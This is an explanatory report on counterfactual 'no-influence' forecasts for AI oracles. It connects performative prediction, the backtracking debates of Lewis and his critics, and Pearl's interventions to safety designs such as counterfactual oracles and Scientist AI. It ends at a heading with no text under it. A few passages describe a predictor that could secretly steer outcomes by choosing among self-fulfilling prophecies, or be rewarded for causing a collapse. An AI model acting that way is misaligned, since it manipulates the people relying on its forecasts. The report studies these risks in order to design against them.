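# Backtracking and Non-Backtracking Counterfactuals for a Forecast That Has No Effect

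## The forecast nobody reads, and two ways to imagine it

A forecast can change the thing it forecasts. When a traffic service predicts a jam, drivers take other roads and the jam may never form. A pessimistic economic forecast can make investors pull back, which weakens the economy further. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces the debate about such effects to the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1928 and the sociologist Robert Merton's 1948 essay on the self-fulfilling prophecy. Machine-learning researchers now call this performative prediction.

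The old debate now matters in practice to people who design AI systems. One idea for keeping a very capable system safe is to let it only answer questions. But people act on the answers, so the system can still influence the world through them. Some designers therefore want to ask the system what would happen if its forecast had no effect, for instance because nobody read it. In this report, that imagined situation is called the no-effect world, and a forecast about it is called a no-influence forecast.

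For the forecast to go unread, something would have had to keep readers away. The no-effect world could include that cause and whatever else it would have brought about, or it could match ours exactly up to the moment when the forecast goes unread. These two versions of the world can lead to different forecasts.

### A profit of 100, 130 or 175

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) imagined 26 companies whose investors and customers pay attention to an AI forecaster. If nobody sees the forecast, each company earns a baseline profit. If the public sees it, the company earns 70% of that baseline plus 60% of the forecast. In their example, a company with a baseline of 6 and a published forecast of 6 earns 7.8.

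With a baseline of 100, a published forecast p produces a profit of 70 + 0.6p. If the AI announces 100, the profit the company would have made anyway, the company earns 130, and the forecast is wrong because people read it. Announcing 130 raises the profit to 148, and announcing 148 raises it to 158.8. Each correction closes 40% of the remaining distance to 175, where the forecast matches the profit, since 70 + 0.6 × 175 = 175. So 175 is the one self-consistent forecast, meaning one that comes true once people have heard it and acted on it, while the no-influence forecast is still 100.

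Both numbers are correct, but they are answers to different questions. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) distinguishes private predictions, which might sit in a desk drawer, from public ones. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to produce the private prediction, using only episodes in which they withheld the forecast from the public. Its error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones. More training of the same kind would not have helped, because publishing a forecast changes what the company earns.

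### Why anyone would prefer 100

An investor who wants to know next year's profit should prefer 175. The case for 100 starts from the fact that the company example is unusual in having exactly one self-consistent forecast, whereas some situations have none. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a stylised epidemic in which policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always works. Any forecast above one half guarantees few infections and any other forecast guarantees many, so no forecast can be right.

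Still other situations have several accurate forecasts, and these worry safety researchers more. Heitzig's example is a founder who asks an AI how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. If the AI says 0.1, funding and effort fall and 0.1 is accurate. If it says 0.9, everyone works harder and 0.9 is accurate. An answer of 0.8 would also be accurate, though only precariously. Something other than accuracy must therefore determine which of the three the AI reports, and this decides the founder's future on grounds she never supplied. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a purely predictive system called Scientist AI, raises the same concern that a predictor could in effect choose freely among self-fulfilling prophecies. If it had acquired a hidden preference, it could act on that preference without ever making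 an inaccurate forecast.

What the company would earn if nobody read the forecast does not depend on what the forecast says, so the no-influence question has one right answer, with no choice among several. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* therefore suggests asking for the probability of an event on the assumption that the AI's output has no influence on reality, for example because someone deletes it immediately.

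The same paper adds the condition that the assumption must be consistent with what the system already knows. A conditional probability is the probability that two things happen together divided by the probability of the one assumed. If the system is certain that people will read its forecast, the assumption that they won't has probability zero. The ratio becomes zero over zero, any number would satisfy the training objective, and the system would again be free to choose. Writing "assume nobody reads this" into the question therefore works only if there is a definite way for that to happen, or a definite rule for imagining it anyway.

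Heitzig objects to the question itself. Whoever reads the answer knows that the premise is false, because they are reading it. If the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the answer describes a situation the reader isn't in. This objection seems right for the founder, since she is asking largely about her own reaction. It has less force when people want a baseline to help them decide what to do. Zezulka and Genin discuss a model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a *lower* risk of death than other patients. The figure was accurate, but only because hospitals had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care. Doctors who relied on it to send these patients home would have made it false. The doctors needed to know how such patients would fare under each treatment, including the ones they weren't going to get. Zezulka and Genin argue that questions about situations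 that don't occur are usually the right ones when a prediction is supposed to guide a decision. Asking what happens if nobody reads the forecast is also a question of this kind, though not quite the same one the doctors faced.

The designers have partly moved away from the no-effect question. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose asking during training how likely an event would be if the system were to output q, for many values of q. They concede that answering these questions accurately "remains an open problem". In the most detailed version so far, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) treat a released prediction as set from outside the predictor. If several answers are self-consistent, separate code picks one by explicit, auditable rules. The difficulty about imagined worlds remains, because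 "if you were to output q" is a supposition about the forecast, just as "if nobody read this" is, and one can ask of either what else would have been different.

### Jim, Jack and yesterday's quarrel

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, and its "if" part is called the antecedent. The best-known example of an antecedent that can be imagined in two ways comes from *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (Lewis, 1979). Lewis took the story from the philosopher Downing.

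Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack surely wouldn't give it. But Jim is proud, and would never ask a favour of someone he had just quarrelled with. So if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack, who is generous when nobody has crossed him, would help.

Each line of reasoning seems fine on its own, but they lead to opposite answers because they rest on different assumptions about yesterday. Someone who says that Jack would refuse keeps the quarrel in place and imagines that Jim somehow overcame his pride. This is a non-backtracking reading, in which everything before the antecedent stays as it was and only what follows may differ. Someone who says that Jack would help reasons from the request back to what must have led to it, and changes that too. This is a backtracking reading, in which events before the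 antecedent, or its causes, may also differ.

Lewis held that counterfactuals are vague and that context settles how to take them, so he did not think either answer was simply a mistake. He compared the case to that of Caesar commanding in the Korean War, where one can say that he would have used the atom bomb or that he would have used catapults, but not both together. Lewis did think that people ordinarily hold the past fixed. They go along with a backtracking argument when someone offers one, and then they slip back. If someone asks whether Jim's pride is doing him any harm, the natural reply is no, because Jack would only turn him down, and that reply assumes the quarrel still happened. Lewis also noticed that backtracking goes most naturally with the clumsier phrase "would have to have been", which he admitted using on purpose to draw his readers into backtracking.

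### The bottled-water town

Suppose that every evening an AI predicts whether a town's shops will run out of bottled water the next day, and the local newspaper prints the prediction in the morning. If the newspaper prints a warning, readers rush out and buy water they don't need. Some mornings no newspaper appears, either because a storm in the night cut the power or because the press broke down. A storm also makes people want more water, whether or not they have read the newspaper, but a broken press doesn't.

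The town wants to keep panic buying out of the forecast, so it asks for the no-influence version, which predicts whether the shops will run out if nobody reads it. Suppose the night was in fact clear, the press ran, and the whole town read a warning at breakfast. If nobody had read the forecast, would there have been a storm?

One resident says of course not, because the night was clear and we are imagining away only the newspaper. Another says that newspapers in this town don't go missing for no reason. If this one hadn't appeared, a storm might well have stopped it, and people would then have wanted more water because of the storm. The second resident reasons about the newspaper the way one reasons about Jim's pride. On that view, how much weight the storm should get depends on how often storms and breakdowns happen. But those frequencies don't settle whether the storm should get any weight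 at all.

### The town as a causal model

Much of the recent work on this question uses structural causal models, a framework that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gives the standard definition. A model contains background variables, whose causes it leaves out, and other variables. Each of the other variables has an equation that determines its value from its direct causes, which may include background variables. Once the background variables have values, the equations determine all the others.

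For the town, on a day when the forecast is a warning, and assuming for simplicity that every storm cuts the power, the equations are these:

| Variable | What determines it |
|---|---|
| Storm | Overnight weather conditions |
| Press breakdown | Wear and faults in the machine |
| Forecast read | Yes, unless there is a storm or a breakdown |
| Panic buying | Yes, if people read the warning |
| Shops run out | Yes, if ordinary demand, storm demand and panic buying together exceed the stock |

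In a diagram of this example, each variable is a point, with an arrow to it from each of its direct causes. "Storm" and "press breakdown" are at the top, and each has an arrow to "forecast read". Another arrow runs from "forecast read" to "panic buying", and another from "panic buying" to "shops run out" at the bottom. "Storm" also has an arrow directly to "shops run out". Without that direct arrow, the water forecast would be the same whichever resident was right.

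In such a model, one can either intervene to make "the forecast went unread" true or condition on it. An intervention, which Pearl writes do(), sets a variable from outside. It replaces the equation for "forecast read" with the value "no" and leaves every other equation alone. This removes the arrows into "forecast read" from the diagram, so the change can affect only what is downstream, namely panic buying and the shops. Conditioning treats the event as something one has learned, and updates beliefs about everything correlated with it, including its causes. A visitor who finds no newspaper on the doorstep has some reason to suspect a storm, but a thief who left the doorstep empty by stealing the whole print run from the delivery van does not.

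A numerical example from von Kügelgen and colleagues shows how large the gap can be. Let X be a random quantity centred on 0, let Y be X plus independent noise of the same spread, and let Z be X plus Y plus some further noise. Someone who *learns* that Y is 3 should guess that half of it came from X, so the best estimates are 1.5 for X and 4.5 for Z. Someone who *sets* Y to 3 learns nothing about X, so the estimates are 0 and 3. Heitzig points out that for an AI's own reports, the distinction matters only if the AI models the process that produces them. If someone just gives it hypothetical reports from outside, learning and setting are equivalent.

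Neither operation is yet a counterfactual about that morning, because the newspaper did appear. The night was clear and the press was working, so the equations set "forecast read" to yes. There are only two ways to change it to no. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe the non-backtracking option as keeping the background variables and overriding an equation, so that the weather is the same but the newspaper doesn't appear. The backtracking option keeps every equation and changes the background variables, preferably only slightly, so that either the weather or the press was different. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) makes the same distinction.

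Pearl's interventions are non-backtracking. Lewis's account, which uses possible worlds rather than equations, is harder to classify. On this kind of account, a counterfactual is true if its "then" part holds in the worlds most like ours in which the antecedent is true. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) observes that this definition alone does not rule out backtracking. If a world with a storm were more like ours than a world where the newspaper vanished on a clear night, it would be true that had the newspaper been missing, there would have been a storm.

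## Keeping the past fixed: Lewis's small miracles

Ruling out the storm requires a standard for what makes one imagined world more like ours than another. Lewis tried to work this out from the way people already reason. He observed that if he had typed different words today, there would be different words on the page tomorrow. People might also give an answer if asked whether yesterday would have been different, but he doubted that any answer would seem clearly true. Someone who imagines taking revenge today for a wrong done last year doesn't wonder whether the wrong would still have happened. Lewis concluded that the future depends on the present while the past ordinarily does not, and he wanted a theory of counterfactuals that explained the difference.

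The habit is also useful. A resident who asks what would have happened if nobody had read the newspaper can rely on records of last night's weather and of how many bottles the shops had at closing time. If the supposition could have changed these facts, the resident would first have to work out how. Lewis added that extensive backtracking would make counterfactuals useless, because we know too little to tell which ones would be true. He took this argument from another philosopher, who later withdrew it. Bennett (1984), in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, argued instead that people can keep using facts about the past without a rule that fixes it. They assume that a past fact would still have held unless they see an obvious reason to doubt it.

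That seems a fair description of how people treat last year's wrong. But in the town there *is* an obvious reason for doubt, because storms are one of the two things that stop the newspaper. So usefulness alone doesn't settle the residents' argument, and the answer depends largely on how Lewis measured likeness.

### Nixon and the button

On Lewis's exact definition, "if A, then C" is true if some world where A and C both hold is more like ours, overall, than any world where A holds and C doesn't.

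The philosopher Kit Fine and, independently, Bennett thought this gave absurd results. Suppose President Nixon had a button that launched nuclear missiles, everything was in working order, and no one could stop the attack. If he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses it and the signal fails in the wire looks far more like ours than a world in ruins does. So on Lewis's definition, it seems false that there would have been a war.

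Lewis replied that offhand impressions of likeness were the wrong ones to use. He worked back from the counterfactuals that people accept to the kind of likeness that would make them true. He also assumed that the laws of nature are deterministic, so that two worlds that both obey them perfectly are either alike at all times or never exactly alike. Then he compared several worlds in which Nixon presses the button:

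- History matches ours until shortly before the moment. Then a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, contrary to the laws of nature, and he presses the button. Nothing else breaks the laws, and the missiles fly.
- Nothing ever breaks the laws. Because this world differs from ours when Nixon presses the button, it must differ at every other time too, however far back one looks.
- The extra neurons fire and Nixon presses the button, but another tiny miracle makes the signal vanish on its way to the rockets. There is no war. Still, Nixon is trembling, his fingerprint is on the button, a tape has recorded the click, and light from the scene is on its way into outer space.
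- The extra neurons fire, Nixon presses the button, and an enormous miracle then removes the signal, the fingerprint, his memory of it, the click, the light and every other trace. From then on, this world matches ours exactly.

The world with the war and the unchanged past is the one that people have in mind when they talk about what would have happened. To make it the closest, Lewis ranked four considerations, starting with the most important:

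1. Avoid big, widespread and varied breaches of law.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches our world *exactly* as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local breaches of law.
4. Give approximate resemblance little or no weight, even in matters that people care about a great deal.

The cover-up world does worse on the most important standard. The perfectly lawful world ranks lower on exact match because it differs from ours at every moment. The world with the vanishing signal stops matching ours at the same moment as the world with the war, but it needs an extra small miracle. It then resembles our peaceful world only approximately, which hardly counts.

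Under determinism, the present could differ only if the past were different or a law of nature were broken. Lewis preferred a small breach, such as a few neurons firing contrary to the laws of nature, to a history that differs all the way back. He called such a breach a "miracle", meaning only that it conflicts with the laws of *our* world. It can't conflict with the laws of the world where it happens, because a law with an exception wouldn't be a law there.

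Bennett asked why exact match should rank so high. If Lewis had banned all miracles, it would still have been true that pressing the button would start a war, so the Nixon example doesn't justify that part of the ranking. The objection seems right. Lewis included exact match to keep the past fixed, so it can't also be independent evidence that the past stays fixed.

Lewis could fairly claim that his standards don't mention earlier and later. By those standards, a world with a different past that matched ours exactly from today onwards would be just as close, if a small miracle could produce it. Lewis thought that no small miracle could. A small change in Nixon's brain is enough to make him press the button, but the traces of his pressing it soon spread everywhere, and removing each one would take its own miracle. On this account, the past is fixed because events in our world happen to leave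 very many traces. Lewis accepted that the asymmetry would disappear in a world containing only one atom.

Lewis still allowed backtracking in conversations like the one about Jim's pride, but he did not describe the ranking that such conversations require. Another reason he treated the fixed past as standard was that he wanted to define causes in terms of counterfactual dependence. If backtracking counterfactuals counted, today's events could come out as causes of yesterday's.

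### The transition period

Even on the standard reading, the past has to differ slightly from what actually happened. Lewis imagined a match that lies still, a foot from the striking surface, until a certain moment. If someone had struck it at that moment, it wouldn't have travelled the foot instantly. So the miracle happens slightly earlier, and events follow ordinary laws from then until the antecedent.

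Bennett showed what happens without such a transition. The philosopher Frank Jackson had proposed that when we reason forwards, the past stays exactly as it was right up to the antecedent. Adlai Stevenson lost the November 1952 US presidential election to Dwight Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953. If Stevenson had been president that February, then on Jackson's rule Eisenhower would still have taken office and Stevenson would have replaced him within weeks. Surely Stevenson would have won the election instead. Lewis can say so, because a *small* miracle that made Stevenson president would have to come before the vote. But "he would have won in November" is a statement about the past, and it comes out true on the supposedly non-backtracking reading.

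Bennett took this as a sign that ordinary speech has no deep division between standard and special readings. He thought the story of Jim and Jack misleads people about this. One half of the story keeps Jack's anger and ignores Jim's pride, and the other half does the reverse. Anyone who switches facts halfway through will get conflicting answers, whether they reason forward or backward in time.

The transition can also be long. Tomkow and Vihvelin, in *The Temporal Asymmetry of Counterfactuals*, discuss what would have happened if John F. Kennedy had run for a second term, which requires going back at least far enough to prevent his assassination. They accuse Lewis of shifting between the claim that the past would have been exactly the same and the claim that it would have been different in no definite way. His theory requires the past to be exactly the same before the miracle but allows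 indefinite differences after it. Lewis hoped for that indefiniteness because, if the transition could go in several ways, no detailed statement about it would be true, and he wouldn't have to explain why the present doesn't cause the recent past.

For the town's forecaster, this means that the no-effect world is the same as the real world until a single departure, and differs after that only in what follows from the departure.

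### Where the forecast could go astray

A miracle could have kept the town from reading its warning. It could have happened in the readers' heads, in the press, or in the mind of the official who asked for the forecast.

| Where the miracle happens | What stays as it was | What people would find afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' attention, at breakfast | The night's weather, the forecast and the printed newspapers | Thousands of newspapers carrying a warning that nobody noticed |
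| The press, during the night | The weather, the forecast and the decision to ask for it | Empty doorsteps, and staff puzzling over a part that broke without any wear |
| The official's decision, the evening before | Everything up to that evening, including the clear weather | A newspaper with a gap in it, and an official who can't explain having forgotten |

There is no storm in any of these worlds. For a storm to occur on a night that was in fact clear, the weather would have to diverge from its actual course long before the press was due to run. That would lose a stretch of exact match that a press failure preserves, and the press failure needs only a small miracle. So by Lewis's standards the first resident is right, however often storms stop the newspaper. The forecaster should still give a storm its usual probability, because the night is yet to come when it makes its prediction. But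 it shouldn't raise that probability on the grounds that the newspaper is missing.

The three miracles are not equally good ways of reaching the no-effect world. The official's lapse requires a change in only one brain, but then there is no forecast at all, whereas in the no-effect world there is a forecast that nobody reads. The readers' lapses leave the forecast printed and delivered, which is closer to what the town asked about, but they require something to go wrong in thousands of brains at once.

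*David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time* (Pruss 2003) describes a case with the same structure. This time Nixon presses the button, after an inner struggle whose outcome depended on a single neuron. But the Soviets have secretly fitted a thousand independent devices along the cable, and these cut off the signal. If none of the devices had gone off, there would have been a nuclear war, but Lewis's standards make this counterfactual false. Stopping the devices directly would take a thousand miracles, whereas a single miracle in Nixon's brain would keep him from pressing the button, and the devices would then have no signal to react to. The closest world in which no device goes off is therefore one with no signal and no war.

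In the town, "if nobody had read the forecast" could go wrong in the same way. The resident may be thinking of a newspaper that arrived but was ignored, while the closest world by Lewis's standards is one where no newspaper arrived. Pruss suggests that people who use a negative antecedent usually have a positive situation in mind, and that the difficulty goes away once they state it, in this case that the signal was sent and the devices failed. Residents could similarly ask what would have happened if the newspaper had arrived as usual and everyone had overlooked the forecast.

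The wording matters because the traces can affect the outcome. Some people who find no newspaper on their doorstep might take it as a sign of trouble and stock up on water. They would also miss everything else in the newspaper, perhaps including an advertisement for half-price bottled water. A forecaster has to count these effects if the counterfactual is a broken press, but not if it is inattentive readers. The problem is smaller for a system whose output passes through a single file. In the proposal for Scientist AI, the counterfactual is that someone deletes the output immediately, and a small miracle could bring that about at the last moment, in one place and with few traces.

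### A late miracle or an early one

Bennett described the general trade-off. An earlier miracle can be smaller, because ordinary causes have time to build on it, but a later one preserves more of the actual past. In the town, a single broken part at three in the morning would have the same effect as thousands of separate lapses at breakfast.

Lewis's ranking settles that comparison if the thousands of lapses amount to a big miracle, which isn't quite certain. Bennett reports that Lewis later stopped considering whether a miracle was spread out in space and time, and considered only the number and variety of its breaches. Thousands of people overlooking the same page would be many breaches, but all of one kind.

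When two miracles are both small, Lewis's ranking favors the later one, which leads to strange results. Bennett takes an example from the philosopher John Pollock. A coat hung in a cloakroom overnight and was still there at noon. A theft was as likely during the night as in the morning, and either would have required only a tiny change in someone's brain. Yet by Lewis's standards, if the coat had been gone by noon, someone would have taken it in the morning, because that preserves several more hours of the actual past.

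The same thing happens with newspapers. Suppose the press is old and breaks down every month, while the delivery van is new and has never failed. The van leaves three hours after the press runs, so by Lewis's standards, if no newspapers had reached the town, the van would have broken down. Nobody who knew the two machines would say that. Which machine failed might not matter to the water forecast, but it would if a stranded van blocked the road to the shops.

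In a 2024 blog post, *A fork time puzzle*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz examines the obvious repair, which Bennett adopted in later work. If the antecedent covers a stretch of time, the imagined world can diverge from the actual one before that stretch begins, so either theft is possible. Schwarz used to think this solved the problem, but he found two difficulties. Suppose an early theft and a late theft would each have led to the same result, and there was no other way to lose the coat. Then surely any theft would have led to that result. The repair no longer guarantees this, because the imagined world can diverge at one moment when we ask about a theft in general and at another when we ask about the late theft.

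The other difficulty, which bears more directly on the storm, is that moving the departure earlier tends to allow backtracking. If the imagined world leaves ours before Jim and Jack quarrel, the easiest way for proud Jim to ask for help today is for the quarrel never to happen. So the claim "if Jim had asked yesterday morning or today, Jack would have helped" should be true, although it sounds false. Likewise, if the no-effect world could leave ours several days before the newspaper was due, a storm would be one of the ways for the newspaper to fail. Schwarz ends undecided. The theory doesn't provide a good way to choose between a press and a van, but the town can avoid this problem in practice by specifying in the question when things go wrong and what fails.

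### The egg that was never cracked

The objections so far concern where the miracle goes. Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, challenges the claim that small miracles favour a fixed past at all. In his example, a cook named Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it has cooked. Lewis would say that in the closest world where she doesn't crack the egg, a few neurons fire differently just before 8:00 and she puts it back in the fridge.

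Elga starts from 8:05 instead and runs the laws backwards. In reverse, the egg uncooks, and vibrations in the pan and waves in the air converge on it and throw it up into its shell. This is physically possible, but it needs an extraordinarily precise arrangement of molecules. If a few molecules in the pan are in different places at 8:05, they knock their neighbours off course, those knock others, and the waves never form. The egg then stays in the pan and, still in reverse, cools and eventually rots.

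Played forwards, this world contains a puddle of rotten slime that formed in the pan long ago, gradually became fresher, warmed up, and was a cooked egg by 8:05. Gretta remembers cracking the egg and a neighbour's videotape shows her doing so, but these and all other traces of the event are false. The world contains only one small miracle, at 8:05, and matches ours perfectly from then on. The false traces are already there before 8:05 because the altered past leads up to them, so they don't require the huge miracle that Lewis had assumed. Elga argues that many everyday processes behave like this, including milk mixing into coffee and glasses shattering.

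If the argument extends from one kitchen to a whole town, then shifting a few molecules in the town's state at nine in the morning and running the laws backwards gives a past in which nobody read the newspaper. From nine o'clock onwards everything matches the actual day, so the residents "remember" a warning they never read and rush out to buy water, and the shops run out. If that world is as close to ours as one with a broken press, Lewis can no longer say that there would have been no panic buying if nobody had read the forecast.

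Elga's argument undermines Lewis's explanation of why the past stays fixed, but it doesn't show that unread forecasts cause panic. The first resident can still maintain that the night would have been clear, but can't derive this from the four standards and the way events leave traces. The claim needs another basis, such as the usefulness of known facts about the past or the town's purpose in asking.

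Pruss offers a partial defence. "Gretta didn't crack the egg" is another negative antecedent, and people who say it mean that she left an intact egg uncracked, not that the egg had been lying broken in the pan all along. For the forecast, one would similarly specify that an ordinary newspaper arrived and its readers overlooked the page, which excludes some of the stranger pasts. But Pruss thinks the trouble extends to positive antecedents. Suppose a neuron in Nixon's brain had fired, though in fact it didn't. Lewis cuts the neuron off from its normal causes and lets its effects follow. One could equally cut it off from its normal effects and let the past adjust, and Pruss sees no neutral reason to call this a bigger miracle. If our universe has a longer future than past, the world with the altered past would even match ours for longer. He concludes that Lewis's theory seems to work because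 people mostly ask about events for which they can easily imagine a small cause shortly beforehand.

A more direct response is to stipulate what Lewis hoped to derive. Pruss discusses an account by Douglas Kutach that considers only worlds that, like ours, begin in a state of low entropy (roughly, a highly ordered state). This should exclude pasts in which slime turns into fresh eggs. Pruss rightly objects that the account assumes the asymmetry, but that matters only to someone trying to explain it. A bigger limitation here is that a stormy night is compatible with an orderly beginning of the universe, so Kutach's restriction alone wouldn't settle the argument about the newspaper.

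Lewis described a rule that keeps the world exactly as it was until a transition period shortly before the antecedent, changes no more than necessary during the transition, and then lets the actual laws take over. He rejected it as a general theory because it can't handle suppositions about no particular time, such as "if kangaroos had no tails", and because it rules out backward causation by definition, even in stories about time travel. But he accepted that it works in ordinary cases, and a supposition about a newspaper on a particular morning is an ordinary case.

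The rule still doesn't specify how long the transition should last. Tomkow and Vihvelin suspect that it is circular, because the transition has to be long enough to remove whatever would have been different if the antecedent were true, and what would have been different is the kind of question the rule was supposed to answer. A town that wants a forecast can avoid the circle by specifying the details itself: the night is as it was, the press stops at three, and nobody gets a newspaper. Residents who think a storm should have been among the possibilities will then have to object to how the town posed the question.

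## Keeping the past fixed in a causal model: interventions

A causal model is a standard way to write down such a specification. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, reads "had X been x" as an instruction to change the model as little as possible, by the intervention do(X = x). For the town, that means setting "forecast read" to "no". The other equations then determine what would have happened.

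Let u stand for the values of all the background variables. Given u, the altered model yields exactly one value for any outcome Y, which Pearl writes Y_x(u). Since nobody knows u completely, the calculation has to use probabilities. If e is the evidence about what actually happened, it takes three steps:

1. Use e to update the probabilities of the background variables, from P(u) to P(u | e). Pearl calls this abduction.
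2. Replace the equation for X with the value x.
3. Run the altered model with the updated background variables and read off Y.

The probability that Y would have been y is therefore

P(Y_x = y | e) = the sum of P(u | e) over every u for which Y_x(u) = y.

Suppose the night was clear, the press ran, everyone read a warning and the shops sold out. Step 1 rules out a storm and a breakdown. It doesn't determine how much water people would have bought on an ordinary day, but the empty shelves make a high figure more likely. Step 2 sets "forecast read" to "no". In step 3 there is no panic buying, so the shops run out only if ordinary demand exceeded the stock.

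The order of the steps keeps the storm out of the counterfactual. The evidence affects the background variables in step 1, while "forecast read" still has its actual value of "yes". The value changes to "no" only afterwards, when the change can't affect the weather in the model.

Skipping step 1 can give a different answer. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) shows this with a fire that needs both oxygen and a lit match. Suppose one fair coin decides whether there is oxygen and a second, independent one decides whether a match is lit. Striking a match then starts a fire half the time. But if we already know that there is no fire, the chance that there is oxygen falls to one third, and so does the chance that a match would have started a fire. If a single coin decides both, the absence of fire proves that there is no oxygen, so a match could not have started a fire.

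A forecaster working the evening before has less evidence to use in step 1. It doesn't know whether there will be a storm that night, so it can only assign a storm a probability based on the evening's evidence. Pearl calls such forward-looking questions prospective, and experiments that set X at random can in principle answer them. Questions about what would have happened on a particular morning are harder to test, because nobody can repeat that morning.

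Step 3 also needs the equations themselves, which statistics may not be enough to determine. Balke and Pearl (2013) give an example in *Counterfactual Probabilities*. Bob goes to 90% of the parties that Ann attends and skips 90% of those she misses. Tonight neither is there. Would Bob have come if Ann had? Two explanations fit the attendance records but give different answers. If illness and deadlines explain the parties he misses, the probability is 90%. If he misses her parties only when he is angry with her, and then does the opposite of whatever she does, he would certainly have come. He can't be angry tonight, because then Ann's absence would have led him to attend.

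### Two copies of one morning

Balke and Pearl also represent the calculation with a graph now called a twin network. It contains two copies of the causal diagram, one for the actual world and one for the imagined world, which share their background variables. The imagined copy has no arrows into the altered variable.

| | Actual morning | Imagined morning |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight weather | Clear | The same |
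| Press | Working | The same |
| Ordinary demand | Unknown, probably high | The same unknown value |
| Forecast read | Yes, by its equation | No, by stipulation |
| Panic buying | Yes | No |
| Shops run out | Yes | Only if ordinary demand exceeds the stock |

Abduction can require a great deal of computation. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) explains that a twin network avoids it as a separate step, because ordinary probabilistic inference on the larger network answers the whole question. The larger network needn't be much harder to handle. The computation needed for exact inference depends heavily on treewidth, a measure of how far a network is from being a tree, and *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2022) proves that the twin network's treewidth is at most one more than twice the original's.

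### What replaces the miracle

This procedure and Lewis's standards agree that there would have been no storm on the clear night, and that Nixon would have started a war if he had pressed the button. Step 2 makes only the change that the antecedent needs, so it doesn't also make the signal fail in the wire. Pearl wrote that "principled mini-surgeries" replace Lewis's "elusive 'miracles'", and that any ranking of worlds by similarity is an afterthought. One can still describe the three steps in Lewis's terms, as moving probability from some possible worlds to others. This requires treating worlds with the same history as equally similar, and giving each one probability in proportion to what it had before.

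Lewis was trying to explain why the past stays fixed, whereas a causal model assumes it. Elga's backwards egg doesn't undermine the model, because the model's arrows already run from cause to effect and its rules don't allow computing along them in reverse. This won't satisfy anyone who wants to know where the asymmetry comes from, but it suits a town that only needs a forecast, since residents can look at the diagram and dispute a particular arrow.

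The number of changes no longer matters either. In Pruss's story of the thousand devices on Nixon's cable, Lewis's standards gave the wrong answer because they favoured one miracle in Nixon's brain over a thousand in the devices. In a causal model, we set all thousand devices to "did not go off" and leave Nixon's decision unchanged, so the signal gets through and the war starts.

Similarly, choosing where to put the miracle becomes a matter of choosing which variables to include. If the town adds a variable for "newspaper delivered", setting it to "no" leaves people with empty doorsteps, which arouse suspicion. Setting only "forecast read" to "no" leaves the newspaper on the doorstep, with its water advertisement. Neither choice requires an explanation of how it happened. Pearl imagines Oswald holding his fire "for some unknown reason", and the calculation doesn't use the reason.

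"The past" also means something slightly different in a causal model. Lewis's imagined world matches ours exactly until the miracle, whereas a causal model holds fixed everything that isn't downstream of the change, including later events. In Pearl's example, a player who wins a dollar by guessing the result of a fair coin toss can safely say, "Had I guessed differently, I would have lost." The coin's result is the same in both worlds, even if the toss came after the guess. Similarly, if a shop's freezer in the town fails at noon for reasons unrelated to the change, it also fails at noon in the imagined world.

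Step 2 works only with a definite value. In *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, Pearl notes that the standard structural account excludes antecedents of the form "had X been x₁ or x₂", while Lewis's account covers them. Pearl extends the structural account to these cases by shifting probability among possible worlds. Without such an extension, a resident who asks what would have happened if the press *or* the van had failed has to specify which one.

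### A blank screen inside the model

AI safety researchers began using the twin network soon after Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed an oracle that is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents several safety proposals as causal diagrams with extra symbols for a system's decisions and rewards. It begins with an ordinary forecaster, which predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If enough people trust the forecast, the company may collapse, and the forecaster gets full reward for accuracy. In the diagram, a path runs from the answer through the state of the world to the reward.

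Their diagram of the counterfactual oracle adds a second copy of the world in which nobody reads the answer, and the reward depends on how well the answer fits that copy. Events in the actual world no longer affect the reward, so the system gets no extra reward for causing the collapse. This defines the goal clearly, but somebody still has to find out what happens in the second copy to compute the reward.

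*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposed putting the second copy inside the system, which uses two models. The "learning world" represents the real situation, in which the system displays answers on a screen and people read them. The "planning world" is an altered version in which people always see a blank screen, whatever answer the system has chosen. The system looks for the answer that best describes the future of the planning world, then displays it to its real users. Because answers are erased only in the planning world, the system doesn't have to withhold any from real people, unlike Armstrong and O'Rorke's oracle, which sometimes did.

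It is hard to know how people would behave in front of a blank screen if the screen is never blank. Holtman suggested that the system could learn from occasions when people had asked about something else. If the answer they saw revealed nothing about the current question, it was equivalent to a blank screen for that question.

The choice of substitute matters a great deal in the town. Mornings when the newspaper carried a forecast about something other than water are probably no stormier than usual. But storms caused many of the newspaper's failures to appear, so the mornings without a newspaper are a poor substitute, even though nobody read a forecast then either. A system that learned about the planning world from those mornings would reintroduce the storm's influence through its data, even though its designers had cut the arrow in the diagram.

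### Setting the answer instead of the audience

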